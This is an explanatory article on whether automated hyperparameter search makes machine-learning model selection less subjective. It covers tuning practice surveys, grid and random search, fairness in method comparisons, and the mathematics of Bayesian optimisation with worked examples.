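# Does automated hyperparameter search remove human choice from model selection?

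## What are hyperparameters, and who normally sets them?

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters step by step until the function's outputs match a set of examples reasonably well. Hyperparameters are settings that someone must choose before training starts, such as how big each adjustment should be or how complicated the function may become. People have traditionally chosen them from experience and by trial and error, and a large share of researchers still do. Since about 2012, some researchers have tried to use search algorithms to choose them instead, partly to save labour and partly because a written procedure looks more impartial than one person's hunches. Researchers disagree about how much human choice this removes.

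### Parameters and hyperparameters

In *Hyperparameter Optimization*, Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021) distinguish parameters, which a learning algorithm outputs, from hyperparameters, which it takes as input. The learning rate, probably the best-known hyperparameter, sets the size of the correction that training makes to the parameters at each step. Training is slow if the rate is too small and overshoots if it is too large. A decision tree sorts each case through a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a patient is over 60. Training picks the tests, but the tree's maximum depth, which is the length of the longest chain allowed, is a hyperparameter fixed in advance. Another hyperparameter is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values that discourages the model from fitting every quirk of the training examples.

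Regularisation also shows why training cannot set the hyperparameters as well as the parameters. Training finds the parameter values that minimise the error on the examples plus a penalty. If training also set the strength of the penalty, the result would always be the weakest penalty available, whatever the data, because a weaker penalty makes the total smaller. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) use this in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* to explain why the problem must have two levels. The hyperparameters have to be evaluated separately, on examples that were not used in training.

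### Training, validation and test data

Researchers usually split the data into three sets. They fit the model's parameters on the training set and measure the validation error on the validation set. They use the test set only after choosing a final model, and they should report the test error in the paper.

Tuning therefore consists of two nested loops. The inner loop trains the model with one configuration (a complete assignment of values to the hyperparameters), adjusting the parameters many times. The outer loop picks a configuration, runs the inner loop, records the validation error, and picks another. One pass of the outer loop is called a trial. If we try fifty configurations, the one with the lowest validation error has that error partly because it is good and partly because it happens to suit those particular validation examples. The validation set is then no longer a fair measure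 of the chosen model, so a separate test set is needed.

People also choose how to split the data, a step known as resampling. A single holdout sets aside one portion for scoring, as a rule of thumb one third, and trains on the rest. Cross-validation cuts the data into several equal parts, trains one model for each part using only the other parts, scores each model on the part left out, and averages the scores. It takes more computation than a single holdout and gives a steadier estimate, though still a noisy one.

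Researchers don't always keep tuning and test data separate, as textbooks advise. The organisers of GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, withhold the official test labels, so researchers report results on the public validation portion, and often tune on it as well. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, list some well-known cases, including Google's language model BERT and several widely copied image models. To measure the effect, they split the data afresh in each run, trained a model with each of 30 random configurations, and compared the model with the best validation score to the one with the best test score. They did this 30 times for each of eight model designs on five benchmarks, training 36,000 models. Tuning on the test set inflated accuracy on every benchmark, but the gain was small compared with the variation from resplitting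 the data, and the ranking of the models barely changed when all of them were tuned the same way. It is still unfair to compare a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data, and a longer search guided by test scores might well distort results more than 30 random configurations did.

### The tuning problem, written out

In lightly simplified notation, Bischl and colleagues define the problem like this:

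$$\lambda^* \in \underset{\lambda \in \Lambda}{\arg\min}\ \widehat{\mathrm{GE}}(\mathcal{I}, \mathcal{J}, \rho, \lambda)$$

Hyperparameter search looks for the configuration in the search space with the smallest estimated generalisation error, which is the average error the model would make on new cases from the same source. Franceschi and colleagues give the example of a 2015 experiment in which Yogatama and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to tell positive product reviews from negative ones. The classifier gave each word or short phrase a weight, added up the weights found in a review and converted the total into a probability. It had seven hyperparameters, including the phrase lengths to count, whether to drop very common words, and the type and strength of regularisation.

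| Symbol | Meaning | In the review classifier | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ | one configuration | for example, single words and pairs, strength 0.01, and so on | the search proposes it |
| $\Lambda$ | the search space | seven hyperparameters, with strength between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{5}$ | a person |
| $\mathcal{I}$ | the learning algorithm | logistic regression | a person |
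| $\mathcal{J}$ | the resampling splits | which reviews train the classifier and which score it | a person picks the scheme, usually with a random draw inside it |
| $\rho$ | the performance measure | share of reviews put in the wrong class | a person |
| $\widehat{\mathrm{GE}}$ | estimated generalisation error | the validation error | the computer calculates it |
| $\lambda^*$ | the best configuration in $\Lambda$ | unknown | the search tries to find it |

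The hat on GE marks an estimate, since nobody can measure the error on all future reviews. The search minimises this estimate, $\widehat{\mathrm{GE}}$, which is called the objective. "Arg min" means the configuration at which the objective is lowest, not the lowest value itself. The measure $\rho$ can differ from the loss that training minimises. People usually care about the number of wrong answers, but that number changes in jumps and is hard to minimise directly, so training minimises a smoother loss and the outer loop counts the wrong answers.

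The formula leaves out two inputs: the data, which somebody collected and labelled, and the budget, which is the number of trials, the hours or the money that the search may use. With a finite budget, the search is not guaranteed to reach $\lambda^*$, and it returns the best configuration it has found when the budget runs out. Franceschi and colleagues point out that in practice people tuning hyperparameters aim for a decent improvement over some starting point, often the settings used last time, and seldom for the true optimum.

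A person has supplied the data, the algorithm, the search space, the resampling scheme, the performance measure and the budget before any search begins. Even the choices that look like technicalities can matter. Yogatama's team could have searched strengths above $10^{5}$, or left the word-handling settings out of the search, as other researchers had done by fixing them in advance. Their tuned logistic regression reached 91.56 per cent accuracy, against 91.58 for one kind of neural network and 92.22 for a better one, at a time when such networks were the state of the art. Franceschi and colleagues credit part of this result to the decision to tune the word-handling settings.

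The problem is hard because nobody can write down the objective as a formula in $\lambda$. In general, one has to train a model with a configuration to learn how good it is. Franceschi and colleagues give the example of ResNet-50, a mid-sized image network, which takes more than two hours to train on a small standard image collection using one rented cloud machine. With trials this slow, the result depends heavily on which configurations are tried.

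### Hand-tuning, grid search and random search

The oldest way to set hyperparameters is hand-tuning. A researcher tries a configuration, judges from the result what went wrong, and changes something. Someone who knows the model well can skip large areas of the search space. But beginners have little to go on, researchers can end up fitting the validation data without noticing, and it is difficult to trace afterwards how they reached the final configuration.

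Grid search replaces the judgement with a fixed list of values. The researcher chooses a few for each hyperparameter, and the computer tries every combination. Ronald Fisher described essentially this procedure for scientific experiments in the 1930s. Grid search is easy to explain, repeat and run on many machines at once, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters. Three values for each of seven hyperparameters makes $3^7 = 2{,}187$ trials, which would take about six months on one machine at two hours a trial.

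In random search, the researcher gives a range and a distribution for each hyperparameter, and the computer draws configurations at random until the budget runs out. This usually works better than a grid because, as Bergstra and Bengio explained in 2012, typically only a few hyperparameters matter much for a given problem, and nobody knows beforehand which ones. If there are two hyperparameters and only the first has any effect, a three-by-three grid tests just three distinct values of the first in nine trials, while nine random draws test nine.

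If a share $p$ of the search space counts as good, the chance that at least one of $K$ random draws lands there is $1-(1-p)^K$. Franceschi and colleagues suppose that three hyperparameters matter and that a draw is good if it lands in the better half of each one's range, so $p = 1/8$. Then 23 draws give a 95 per cent chance of success, however many irrelevant hyperparameters are also searched. With five that matter, it takes 95 draws. Random search can also leave parts of the space untested. Four random draws over two hyperparameters cover all four quarters of the space only about one time in eleven, while a two-by-two grid always covers them.

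People also choose the distribution from which the search draws values. If the learning rate can lie anywhere from 0.00001 to 0.1 and all values are equally likely, about nine in ten draws land above 0.01. Researchers usually prefer a logarithmic scale, which gives each tenfold step the same chance, so only a quarter of draws land there.

Grid and random search don't use the results of earlier trials to pick later ones, but Bayesian optimisation does, by fitting a probability model to the trials so far. AutoML, short for automated machine learning, extends the search beyond hyperparameters to the choice of learning algorithm and the preparation of the data. *Position: A Call to Action for a Human-Centered AutoML Paradigm* (Lindauer, Karl and colleagues, 2024) says AutoML was meant to speed up the building of good models, help researchers test new algorithms against properly tuned competitors,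 and open machine learning to people with little training in it. Lindauer and colleagues, several of whom build such tools, concede that AutoML has not reached all of its intended users. They also note that full AutoML systems automate the most but are the least flexible, while plain hyperparameter optimisation leaves users to set up the search space and the evaluation themselves.

### What researchers do in practice

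The most direct evidence on machine learning researchers comes from *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* (Bouthillier and Varoquaux, 2020), which questioned researchers with papers at two of the field's leading conferences. Its summary reports that a vast majority of the empirical papers involved tuning. Almost half of those relied on hand-tuning, and most of the rest used grid search. Researchers typically tuned three to five hyperparameters with fewer than 50 model fits. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (2021) reports from the same survey that 80 per cent of the papers at one conference and 88 per cent at the other involved tuning, but only 7 and 6 per cent used anything beyond hand-tuning, grid search or random search. Response rates were 36 and 49 per cent, so the numbers are rough.

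The pattern is similar or stronger in applied fields. *Deep Configuration Performance Learning* (2024) reviews 99 papers that apply deep learning to software configuration. Researchers tuned hyperparameters by hand in 63 of them, used grid search in 25, and used Bayesian optimisation in two.

Later work with practitioners gives a somewhat different picture. Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*, interviewed 20 practitioners and surveyed 71. Hand-tuning again came first, but Bayesian optimisation came second, ahead of grid search and random search. The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because this one asked which methods people had ever used, and most had used at least three, whereas the conference survey asked about particular papers. The team also recruited by email and on social media, which probably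 drew in people with an interest in tuning. The final version of the study, *Practitioner Motives to Use Different Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (Kannengießer, Hasebrook and colleagues, 2025), appeared in December 2025 and is the most recent of these surveys of practice.

*How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) describes the predominant approach in deep learning as a mixture of "idiosyncratic human judgment and semi-automated search methods". Researchers try values on intuition, sweep over a few hyperparameters that they have picked and bounded by judgement, or run a search algorithm, and they often combine these. This seems a fairer account than any tally that assigns each paper a single method, because a researcher who runs a grid, looks at the result and draws a finer grid around the best point has done both hand-tuning and grid search.

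Many hyperparameters are never tuned. Simon, Kolyada and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Hyperparameter Usage and Tuning in Machine Learning Research*, examined 2,000 code repositories and the papers they belong to. Researchers had left most of the available hyperparameters untouched, so they used the defaults picked by whoever wrote the software library. When they did change one, they mostly hard-coded a constant.

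Simon and colleagues also found a large gap between the tuning researchers do and the tuning they report, and other reviews support this. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) covers papers that predict where bugs will appear in programs. Of these, 73 per cent discuss tuning their own model, but only four papers give the best values found, and none give them for the baselines, the existing methods that a new one has to beat. Most authors in the conference survey said that they tuned their baselines too, and perhaps they did, but readers of the fault-prediction papers cannot check whether those baselines were tuned. Reporting in political science is no better. Of the 64 papers from 2016 to 2021 that *The role of hyperparameters in machine learning models* covers, 36 omit the hyperparameter values and 49 give no information on how the values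 were chosen.

Choosing hyperparameters without giving a reason matters most in research whose main purpose is comparison. Developers improve language models by training them further on sample instructions and answers, and researchers rank these datasets by training a model on each and comparing the results. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (2025) documents that researchers often give no reason for the hyperparameters they use in these comparisons, and that a different choice can change which dataset appears better.

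Practitioners told Hasebrook and colleagues that they tune by hand because it teaches them how their model behaves, avoids the work of connecting a search library to a computing cluster, and catches mistakes sooner when the model is new. One preferred it for requirements that are hard to quantify, such as a smooth output. Others kept to grid search because readers in their field already knew it, while Bayesian optimisation would have needed explaining. Hand-tuning is hard for others to repeat because, although a careful researcher may have logged every configuration, the reasons for trying them are usually lost. Hasebrook and colleagues conclude that it is "not replicable at all".

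## Why would automated search make the choice less subjective?

When researchers report that a new method beats an old one, readers usually cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the method and how much from tuning. People complained about this well before Bayesian optimisation became popular. The claim that automation makes model selection less subjective comes more from this complaint than from the labour of tuning.

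### An old complaint about unfair comparisons

In the mid-1990s researchers were proposing many new classifiers (models that sort cases into classes), most of them neural networks. Duin (1996), in *A Note on Comparing Classifiers*, argued that a straightforward fair comparison needs automatic classifiers, which run without any input from the user. But much of the appeal of neural networks came from their flexibility, and a rule against adjusting them would take that away. Duin concluded that it might be impossible to decide whether they were better or worse than traditional techniques.

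Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argues that experts may get better results from the type of model they know best, so an expert in neural networks and an expert in a rival type may disagree about which is better. Inventors who test their own methods are the extreme case. Hand also retells the "ping-pong theorem" from Hoadley, a statistician who built credit scorecards, in which whoever tunes last wins. If Hoadley's team gave their data and their best score to Leo Breiman, the inventor of random forests (models that combine many decision trees), Breiman could build a forest that beat it. If Breiman then told them the forest's score, they could build a scorecard that beat the forest.

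Much of the work on a remedy began outside machine learning, among people who write solvers, programs for hard scheduling and logic problems. In *ParamILS*, Hutter, Hoos and colleagues (2009) ask whether one solver outperforms another because it is fundamentally better or because its developers tuned it more successfully. They propose automatic configuration to "mitigate" the unfairness of comparing unequally tuned solvers. They tested their program on CPLEX, a commercial solver with about 80 settings, whose makers had chosen the defaults with great care. On some kinds of problem, the program found settings that made CPLEX more than ten times faster on average.

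Hutter and colleagues also point out that people who tune by hand are often running an algorithm. They start with some configuration, change one value at a time, keep each change that helps, and stop when no single change does. This procedure gets stuck when improvement requires changing two values at once. When the ParamILS program gets stuck, it makes a few random changes and resumes the search. If hand-tuning is mostly a search of this kind, automating it should lose little, and it gives other people a procedure they can run.

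### What Bergstra, Yamins and Cox proposed

In 2011, Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues applied the argument to neural networks in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*. They noticed that several recent records in image classification had come from tuning simple, existing methods harder. They concluded that tuning is part of the learning algorithm, and thought it would be wrong to infer that the more innovative methods were useless. In their view, a full description of the algorithm therefore includes how much computing time goes to trying configurations and how much to training each one. Without that, they say, nobody can say, for example, how well a deep belief network (a type of neural network popular at the time) does on a given task, because different ways of tuning it give different results.

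In *Making a Science of Model Search*, Bergstra, Yamins and Cox (2012) set out to replace hand-tuning with "a reproducible and unbiased optimization process". They start from an earlier study in which Pinto and Cox changed only the hyperparameters of one family of image models and got results ranging from pure chance to the best then known. The question "how good is this model on that dataset?" is therefore ill-posed, because the answer depends on the hyperparameters. One can instead ask how good a configuration a particular search procedure typically finds in a given amount of time.

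They give no formula for this, but it is easy to write one. Let $S$ be the search procedure, $B$ the budget, and $\hat\lambda_{S,B}$ the configuration that $S$ returns for model $M$ on dataset $D$ when the budget runs out. Then the quality of the model is

$$Q(M, D \mid S, B) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{error}(M, D, \hat\lambda_{S,B})\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the chance elements in the search and the training, and does the work of the word "typically". Suppose method X reaches 8 per cent error after ten trials and never improves, while method Y is at 12 per cent after ten trials and 6 per cent after five hundred. X is better for someone with an afternoon to spare and Y for someone with a computing cluster, and both are right. Under hand-tuning, $S$ is one particular person in one particular month, so nobody else can measure the same $Q$.

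Bergstra, Yamins and Cox also argue that the order in which a researcher tunes methods can affect how they compare. A researcher who has spent three months on method X has learned a good deal about the data and what tends to work on it, and uses that knowledge when tuning method Y. If Y then does better, part of the gain may come from the time spent on X. To measure that part, we would need to know how the same researcher would have tuned Y without first tuning X. A person can't forget three months of work, but a program can start its search on Y with no record of past trials. This seems to me the best part of the argument, because a person could not make this comparison, however honest or careful with records.

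To make such a comparison possible, Bergstra and colleagues split a search into four written parts: a description of the search space, the loss to minimise, the algorithm that proposes the next configuration, and a database of the trials so far. The description can include the choice of whether to use a processing step, so rival image models become points in one large space that a single program can search.

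Bergstra, Yamins and Cox concede that hand-tuning can be efficient, because the inventor of a method knows how it ought to behave and quickly spots when it doesn't, which saves trials. But they argue that search programs had become good enough that this saving no longer justified the lack of a formal procedure. One program matched a skilled expert after about a day on six graphics processors. They also admit that they chose the optimiser settings by hand, after watching how the search behaved on a set of face images, and call this "something of a departure from the spirit of this research". The conference version, *Making a Science of Model Search* (2013), omits that remark and adds that they kept the same settings for the other datasets. Its summary also drops a sentence about making evaluation more impartial but keeps the phrase "reproducible and unbiased".

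### Other reasons for automating

Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012) say in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* that tuning is often a "black art" that relies on long practice, unwritten rules, and sometimes just trying everything. They mainly promise that automated search will get better results than experts do, but their complaint is also about who is able to do the work, because newcomers cannot look up unwritten rules.

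Despite its ambitious title, the 2016 review *Taking the Human Out of the Loop*, by Shahriari, Swersky and colleagues, opens with an argument about complexity and productivity. Large software systems have hundreds or thousands of interacting settings, and no one can reason about all of them at once. That is a good reason to use a search program even if people who tune by hand are perfectly fair.

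Bergstra and Bengio (2012) argue in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* that the difficulty of reproducing hand-tuned results is a major drawback, which holds back both scientific progress and non-experts who want to use the methods. Random trials are independent of one another, so Bergstra and Bengio could use 256 trials on a simple image task to work out what range of scores a much smaller search should produce. Anyone repeating the experiment can therefore check their setup, which a hand-tuner's final score would not let them do. If none of their first four random trials scores above 70 per cent, the problem is probably something other than the hyperparameters.

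Advocates of AutoML now commonly argue that a comparison between methods is fair only if they all receive the same level of tuning.

These complaints use "subjective" for several different faults: the result may depend on who did the tuning, the steps may be unrecorded, the tuner may have favoured one method, or the choice may rest on values about which reasonable people differ. There is a strong case that automation reduces dependence on the tuner and gaps in the record. The case that it also prevents favouritism or settles disagreements about values relies on premises that a search program can't supply.

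### The result depends on who tunes

When two people tune the same model by hand on the same data, the more experienced one can get a lower error. Automated search can remove this difference because, given the same data, search space, objective, budget and random seed (the number that fixes the program's random draws), a program will normally propose the same configurations whoever runs it. Different seeds give somewhat different results, but one can run the search ten times and report the spread, whereas measuring the spread for hand-tuning would take ten experts.

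The argument depends on different people giving the search the same inputs, or on the differences between their inputs mattering little. Critics reply that the expert's skill just moves into choosing the search space. A novice and an expert who both accept a software library's default ranges will get the same result, but both then depend on whoever chose those ranges. The search also has to tune about as well as a competent person, or experts will go back to tuning by hand and the differences between people will return.

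### Nobody recorded the steps

Automated search is easiest to defend as a way of recording how each configuration was chosen, because a program cannot run without written instructions. The rule that picked each configuration is in the code, whereas a hand-tuner's log usually lacks the reasons for each trial. Franceschi and colleagues want researchers to publish the search algorithm, the resources it used and the search space. The argument depends on researchers doing this, but needs little else. Grid search and random search can be documented as well as Bayesian optimisation can, so the argument supports having a stated procedure without favouring any particular one.

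The argument that automated search makes the choice less subjective also assumes that the search was all of the tuning. If a researcher runs a search, dislikes the result, widens a range, runs it again and publishes only the second run, the published record is accurate and anyone can reproduce the result, but the record omits the researcher's decision to widen the range on a hunch. Even a complete record doesn't make a choice good, since a search over badly chosen values is also reproducible.

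### The tuner favours one method

*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix and Eugster, 2012) describes how researchers can bias comparisons toward their own method without any dishonesty. If a bug slightly worsens a rival method's results, they tend to accept the poor numbers, but they keep looking for the error when their own method disappoints. They may set the rival's hyperparameters badly, pick a variant that specialists know to be weak, or leave out the strongest rivals. Boulesteix and Eugster note that for twelve years, hundreds of researchers had claimed that their new method for classifying gene-expression data beat the existing ones, which suggests that something was wrong with the comparisons.

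Automated search would remove the subjectivity that comes from tuning if the experimenter ran it on every method with equal care, but the program does not enforce this. An author can allow 500 trials for the new method and 20 for the old one, although readers could see the difference if the paper reported the number of trials. Even an author who wants to be fair has to decide what equal tuning means. If one method has three hyperparameters and the other has twelve, the same number of trials explores the smaller space far more thoroughly, while the same number of hours favours whichever model trains faster. The author also knows where the new method works well and can set its search ranges to match, perhaps without noticing.

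Automated search does not prevent other kinds of favouritism. Boulesteix and Eugster describe researchers who look for a dataset on which their method happens to win, and a search program will tune a rival method even if its code contains a bug. Boulesteix and Eugster call for comparison studies by authors who have no new method to promote and are reasonably familiar with all the competitors. They accept that such studies still involve arbitrary choices of datasets and criteria, and they recommend following standard practice for hyperparameters. A neutral team could also use automated search, and the two remedies address different parts of the problem.

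Duin thought that a fair comparison had to forbid the adjustments that made neural networks worth using. Automated search offers a way out of this dilemma. If a program makes the adjustments, a method can be both flexible and automatic, and researchers can again say which method is better for a given search and budget. How convincing this is depends on whether the program can do most of what a skilled user would have done.

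### The choice rests on contestable values

A lender who wants to predict which customers will default has to define default. Hand reports that lenders commonly use three months in arrears, and that four months might be more useful if economic conditions changed. The lender also has to decide how many good customers it is willing to turn away to avoid one bad one. A search program can minimise whatever measure results from these choices. Bergstra and colleagues present this flexibility as a strength of their approach, which works with any real-valued criterion and could look for the smallest or fastest model that reaches a certain accuracy. A person still has to decide what accuracy is enough and whether speed matters more than size.

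Automated search would remove this kind of subjectivity only if it chose the objective itself or used one that everyone concerned already accepted. People sometimes agree on an objective beforehand, as when the organisers of a competition fix the measure and the entrants accept it. Agreement is harder to find outside such settings. Hand complains that analysts too often fit a model by one criterion, judge it by another and care about a third in practice, and he admits that people can seldom say precisely how serious different kinds of mistake are for them.

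Some people cannot state an objective. Shahriari and colleagues describe animation software whose users were good at comparing examples but could not write down a function whose best value was the animation they wanted. The researchers showed them examples, asked for feedback and let Bayesian optimisation choose what to show next, so the automated search still relied on people for its scores.

The strongest argument for automated search is that it makes people commit to their criteria. Someone who tunes by hand and prefers smooth output can act on that preference without mentioning it. With a search program, the same person has to put smoothness into the objective, where colleagues can argue about it, or accept whatever the search returns.

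## How does Bayesian optimisation decide what to try next?

After each trial, Bayesian optimisation predicts how well untried configurations would do, estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and uses both to pick the next configuration to try. This can save many trials, which matters when each takes hours. But someone has to choose the prediction model and the rule for picking configurations, neither of which random search needs.

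### The loop, step by step

Franceschi and colleagues trace the method back to work by Jonas Močkus in the 1970s. It became popular for tuning hyperparameters after three papers in 2011 and 2012, one of them by Snoek and colleagues. Most versions follow the same steps:

1. Run a few starting trials, with configurations drawn at random or spread evenly over the search space.
2. Fit a surrogate model to all the trials so far. For any configuration, this probability model gives a predicted score and a standard deviation, which is roughly how far off the prediction is likely to be.
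3. Find the configuration with the best value of the acquisition function, a formula that combines the prediction and its standard deviation into one number for how useful a trial there would be.
4. Run that trial.
5. Add the result to the record and go back to step 2. When the budget runs out, return the best configuration tried.

Step 3 contains its own search, which is fast because computing the acquisition function takes far less time than training a model. In *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) compute the function at 1,024 points, then follow its slope up to a peak from the best four.

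People also choose how many starting trials to run. Snoek and colleagues began one set of searches with two random configurations, while Hvarfner and colleagues began theirs with thirty. With too few, the surrogate has little data to learn from. But machine learning researchers typically tune with fewer than 50 model fits, and thirty starting trials would use more than half of those. Random draws can also miss parts of the search space, so many programs deliberately spread out the starting trials. Latin hypercube sampling, for example, divides each hyperparameter's range into as many slices as there are trials and puts one trial in each slice.

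### What a Gaussian process predicts

The most common surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to possible curves. If we tune only the learning rate, each curve is one way the validation error could depend on it. Before any trial, the Gaussian process might give smooth curves more probability than jagged ones. Each trial then makes curves that pass far from the observed error very unlikely. At any learning rate, the prediction is the average of the curves, weighted by their probability, and the standard deviation measures their spread. The likely curves nearly agree close to past trials and differ more further away.

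The computer doesn't have to draw these curves. A Gaussian process assumes that the scores of any group of configurations follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several quantities at once), so two formulas give the answer:

$$\mu(\lambda) = m + \mathbf{k}^{\top} C^{-1} (\mathbf{y} - m), \qquad \sigma^2(\lambda) = K(\lambda, \lambda) - \mathbf{k}^{\top} C^{-1} \mathbf{k}$$

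Here $\mu(\lambda)$ is the predicted score of configuration $\lambda$ and $\sigma(\lambda)$ is its standard deviation. The scores of past trials are $\mathbf{y}$, and $m$ is the score the process predicts for every configuration before it has any data. The kernel $K$ measures how strongly the scores of two configurations should vary together. The list $\mathbf{k}$ holds the kernel values between $\lambda$ and each past trial, and the table $C$ holds those between every pair of past trials, with a noise term added along its diagonal.

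The prediction is the starting guess $m$ plus a weighted sum of the differences between past results and $m$. Trials similar to $\lambda$ get more weight, and $C^{-1}$ stops two nearly identical trials from counting twice. The variance shrinks from its initial value as trials accumulate nearby. Its formula doesn't contain $\mathbf{y}$, so for a given kernel the uncertainty depends on where the past trials were, not on how they turned out.

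Suppose we have run one noise-free trial and it scored $-1$, which is good if we are minimising. Let $m = 0$ and $K(\lambda,\lambda) = 1$. For another configuration whose kernel value with that trial is $k$, the prediction is $-k$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-k^2}$. If $k = 0.61$, the prediction is $-0.61$ with a standard deviation of 0.80. If $k = 0.01$, the prediction is almost exactly what it was before the trial.

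Doubling the number of trials makes the calculation for a Gaussian process about eight times longer, and Franceschi and colleagues say it starts to become intractable at a few thousand trials. Kernels are also hard to design for hyperparameters that are categories, or that exist only when another hyperparameter has a certain value, such as the width of a third layer in a network that may have only two. People often use surrogates built from decision trees for such search spaces.

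### Two kernels and what they assume

The kernel carries most of the assumptions about the objective. The two best-known ones both start from a rescaled distance between configurations:

$$r^2 = \sum_{d} \frac{(\lambda_d - \lambda'_d)^2}{\ell_d^2}$$

$$K_{\text{SE}} = \theta_0\, e^{-r^2/2}, \qquad K_{\text{M52}} = \theta_0 \left(1 + \sqrt{5}\,r + \tfrac{5}{3} r^2\right) e^{-\sqrt{5}\,r}$$

The first is the squared exponential kernel and the second is the Matérn 5/2 kernel. The amplitude $\theta_0$ is the variance of the scores before any trial. Each hyperparameter $d$ has its own length scale $\ell_d$, which sets how far it can move before the score becomes hard to predict. A long length scale means the hyperparameter hardly matters. The program usually estimates these numbers from the trials.

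Two configurations one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61 under the squared exponential kernel and 0.52 under Matérn 5/2. At three length scales, the correlations are 0.01 and 0.03. One length scale from the trial in the single-trial example, the same trial gives a prediction of $-0.61$ with a standard deviation of 0.80 under the squared exponential kernel, and $-0.52$ with a standard deviation of 0.85 under Matérn 5/2.

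The two kernels differ mainly in how smooth they assume the objective is. The squared exponential assumes the objective can be differentiated any number of times, so a short stretch of it reveals a lot about the rest. Matérn 5/2 assumes only that it can be differentiated twice. Snoek and colleagues call functions drawn from the squared exponential "unrealistically smooth for practical optimization problems". Validation error can stay flat as the learning rate rises, then shoot up once training becomes unstable, and a very smooth curve fits that badly.

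Snoek and colleagues tested the choice of kernel on a classifier that recognises DNA sequences by a short pattern, or motif, whose position in the sequence is unknown. Earlier researchers had avoided tuning on this task because it took too much computation. They tuned three hyperparameters on a grid of 1,400 combinations, scored each combination on five random half-and-half splits of about 40,000 sequences, and repeated the search 100 times with each kernel. They found that the kernel clearly affected how well the search did, that estimating the length scales was critical, and that the squared exponential was too restrictive for this problem. The 100 repeats average out luck within the search, but the test covered only one type of model and the data for one protein, so the same kernel might not work best on another problem.

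### Three rules for picking the next trial

The surrogate only makes predictions, so the program also needs a rule for choosing between a configuration with a good prediction and one with an uncertain prediction. Someone who always tries the best prediction may get stuck near an early success, while someone who always tries the most uncertain configuration wastes trials on poor regions. Researchers call the two tendencies exploitation and exploration. Write $f^*$ for the lowest error so far, and

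$$\gamma(\lambda) = \frac{f^* - \mu(\lambda)}{\sigma(\lambda)}$$

for the number of standard deviations by which the prediction beats it. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\phi$ for its density, the three classic rules are:

$$\text{PI} = \Phi(\gamma), \qquad \text{EI} = \sigma\left[\gamma\,\Phi(\gamma) + \phi(\gamma)\right], \qquad \text{LCB} = \mu - \kappa\sigma$$

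Probability of improvement (PI) is the chance that the trial beats the best error so far. Expected improvement (EI) is the average amount by which it would beat that error, counting no improvement as zero. The lower confidence bound (LCB) is an optimistic guess at the error, and the program picks the configuration where this guess is lowest. The constant $\kappa$ sets how optimistic the guess is.

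Suppose the best error so far is 0.11. The surrogate predicts an error of 0.10 for setting A, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 0.12 for setting B, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A is probably a little better than the current best, while B is probably worse but might be much better.

For A, $\gamma = (0.11 - 0.10)/0.01 = 1$, so the probability of improvement is $\Phi(1) = 0.84$ and the expected improvement is $0.01 \times (1 \times 0.841 + 0.242) = 0.0108$. For B, $\gamma = -0.25$, which gives a probability of 0.40 and an expected improvement of $0.04 \times (-0.25 \times 0.401 + 0.387) = 0.0115$.

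| Rule | Setting A | Setting B | Next trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of improvement (higher is better) | 0.84 | 0.40 | A |
| Expected improvement (higher is better) | 0.0108 | 0.0115 | B, narrowly |
| Lower confidence bound, $\kappa = 0.5$ (lower is better) | 0.095 | 0.100 | A |
| Lower confidence bound, $\kappa = 1$ (lower is better) | 0.090 | 0.080 | B |

Different rules therefore choose different next trials from the same past trials and the same surrogate, and a person chose the rule. The lower confidence bound picks A when $\kappa$ is below 2/3 and B when it is above. *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the default method of Google's tuning service, which fixes $\kappa$ at 1.8 and would pick B by a wide margin.

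The three rules aren't equally good. Probability of improvement ignores the size of the gain, so it tends to pick safe, small steps. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) explains that if the surrogate's assumptions are right and only one trial remains, no rule does better on average than expected improvement. When more trials remain, a trial can also be useful for what it reveals for later choices, which expected improvement doesn't take into account. Snoek and colleagues chose expected improvement partly because, unlike the lower confidence bound, it has no constant to tune.

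According to *Thinking inside the box* (2022), a tutorial on Bayesian optimisation, expected improvement is the most widely used rule and works especially well when scores are noise-free, but more sophisticated rules are known to beat it when scores are noisy. Validation errors are noisy, so the best error so far may be partly due to luck.

The candidate a rule picks also depends on the choice of surrogate. If the standard deviation for B were 0.038 instead of 0.04, expected improvement would pick A. A small change in a length scale could easily shift the standard deviation by that much.

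### Averaging over kernel settings

After a handful of trials, quite different length scales may fit the results about equally well. The standard approach is to keep only the best-fitting values and carry on as if they were correct. Snoek and colleagues instead average the acquisition function over many plausible values, weighting each by how probable it is given the trials:

$$\hat{a}(\lambda) = \int a(\lambda; \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \text{trials})\, d\theta$$

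Here $\theta$ stands for all the kernel settings together, and $a(\lambda; \theta)$ is the acquisition function for one set of them. Suppose two length scales are equally probable, and A's expected improvement is 0.0108 under both. B's standard deviation is 0.02 under the first and 0.06 under the second, so its expected improvement is 0.0040 or 0.0193. A program that kept only the first length scale would pick A, while one that averaged over both would pick B, whose average expected improvement is 0.0116.

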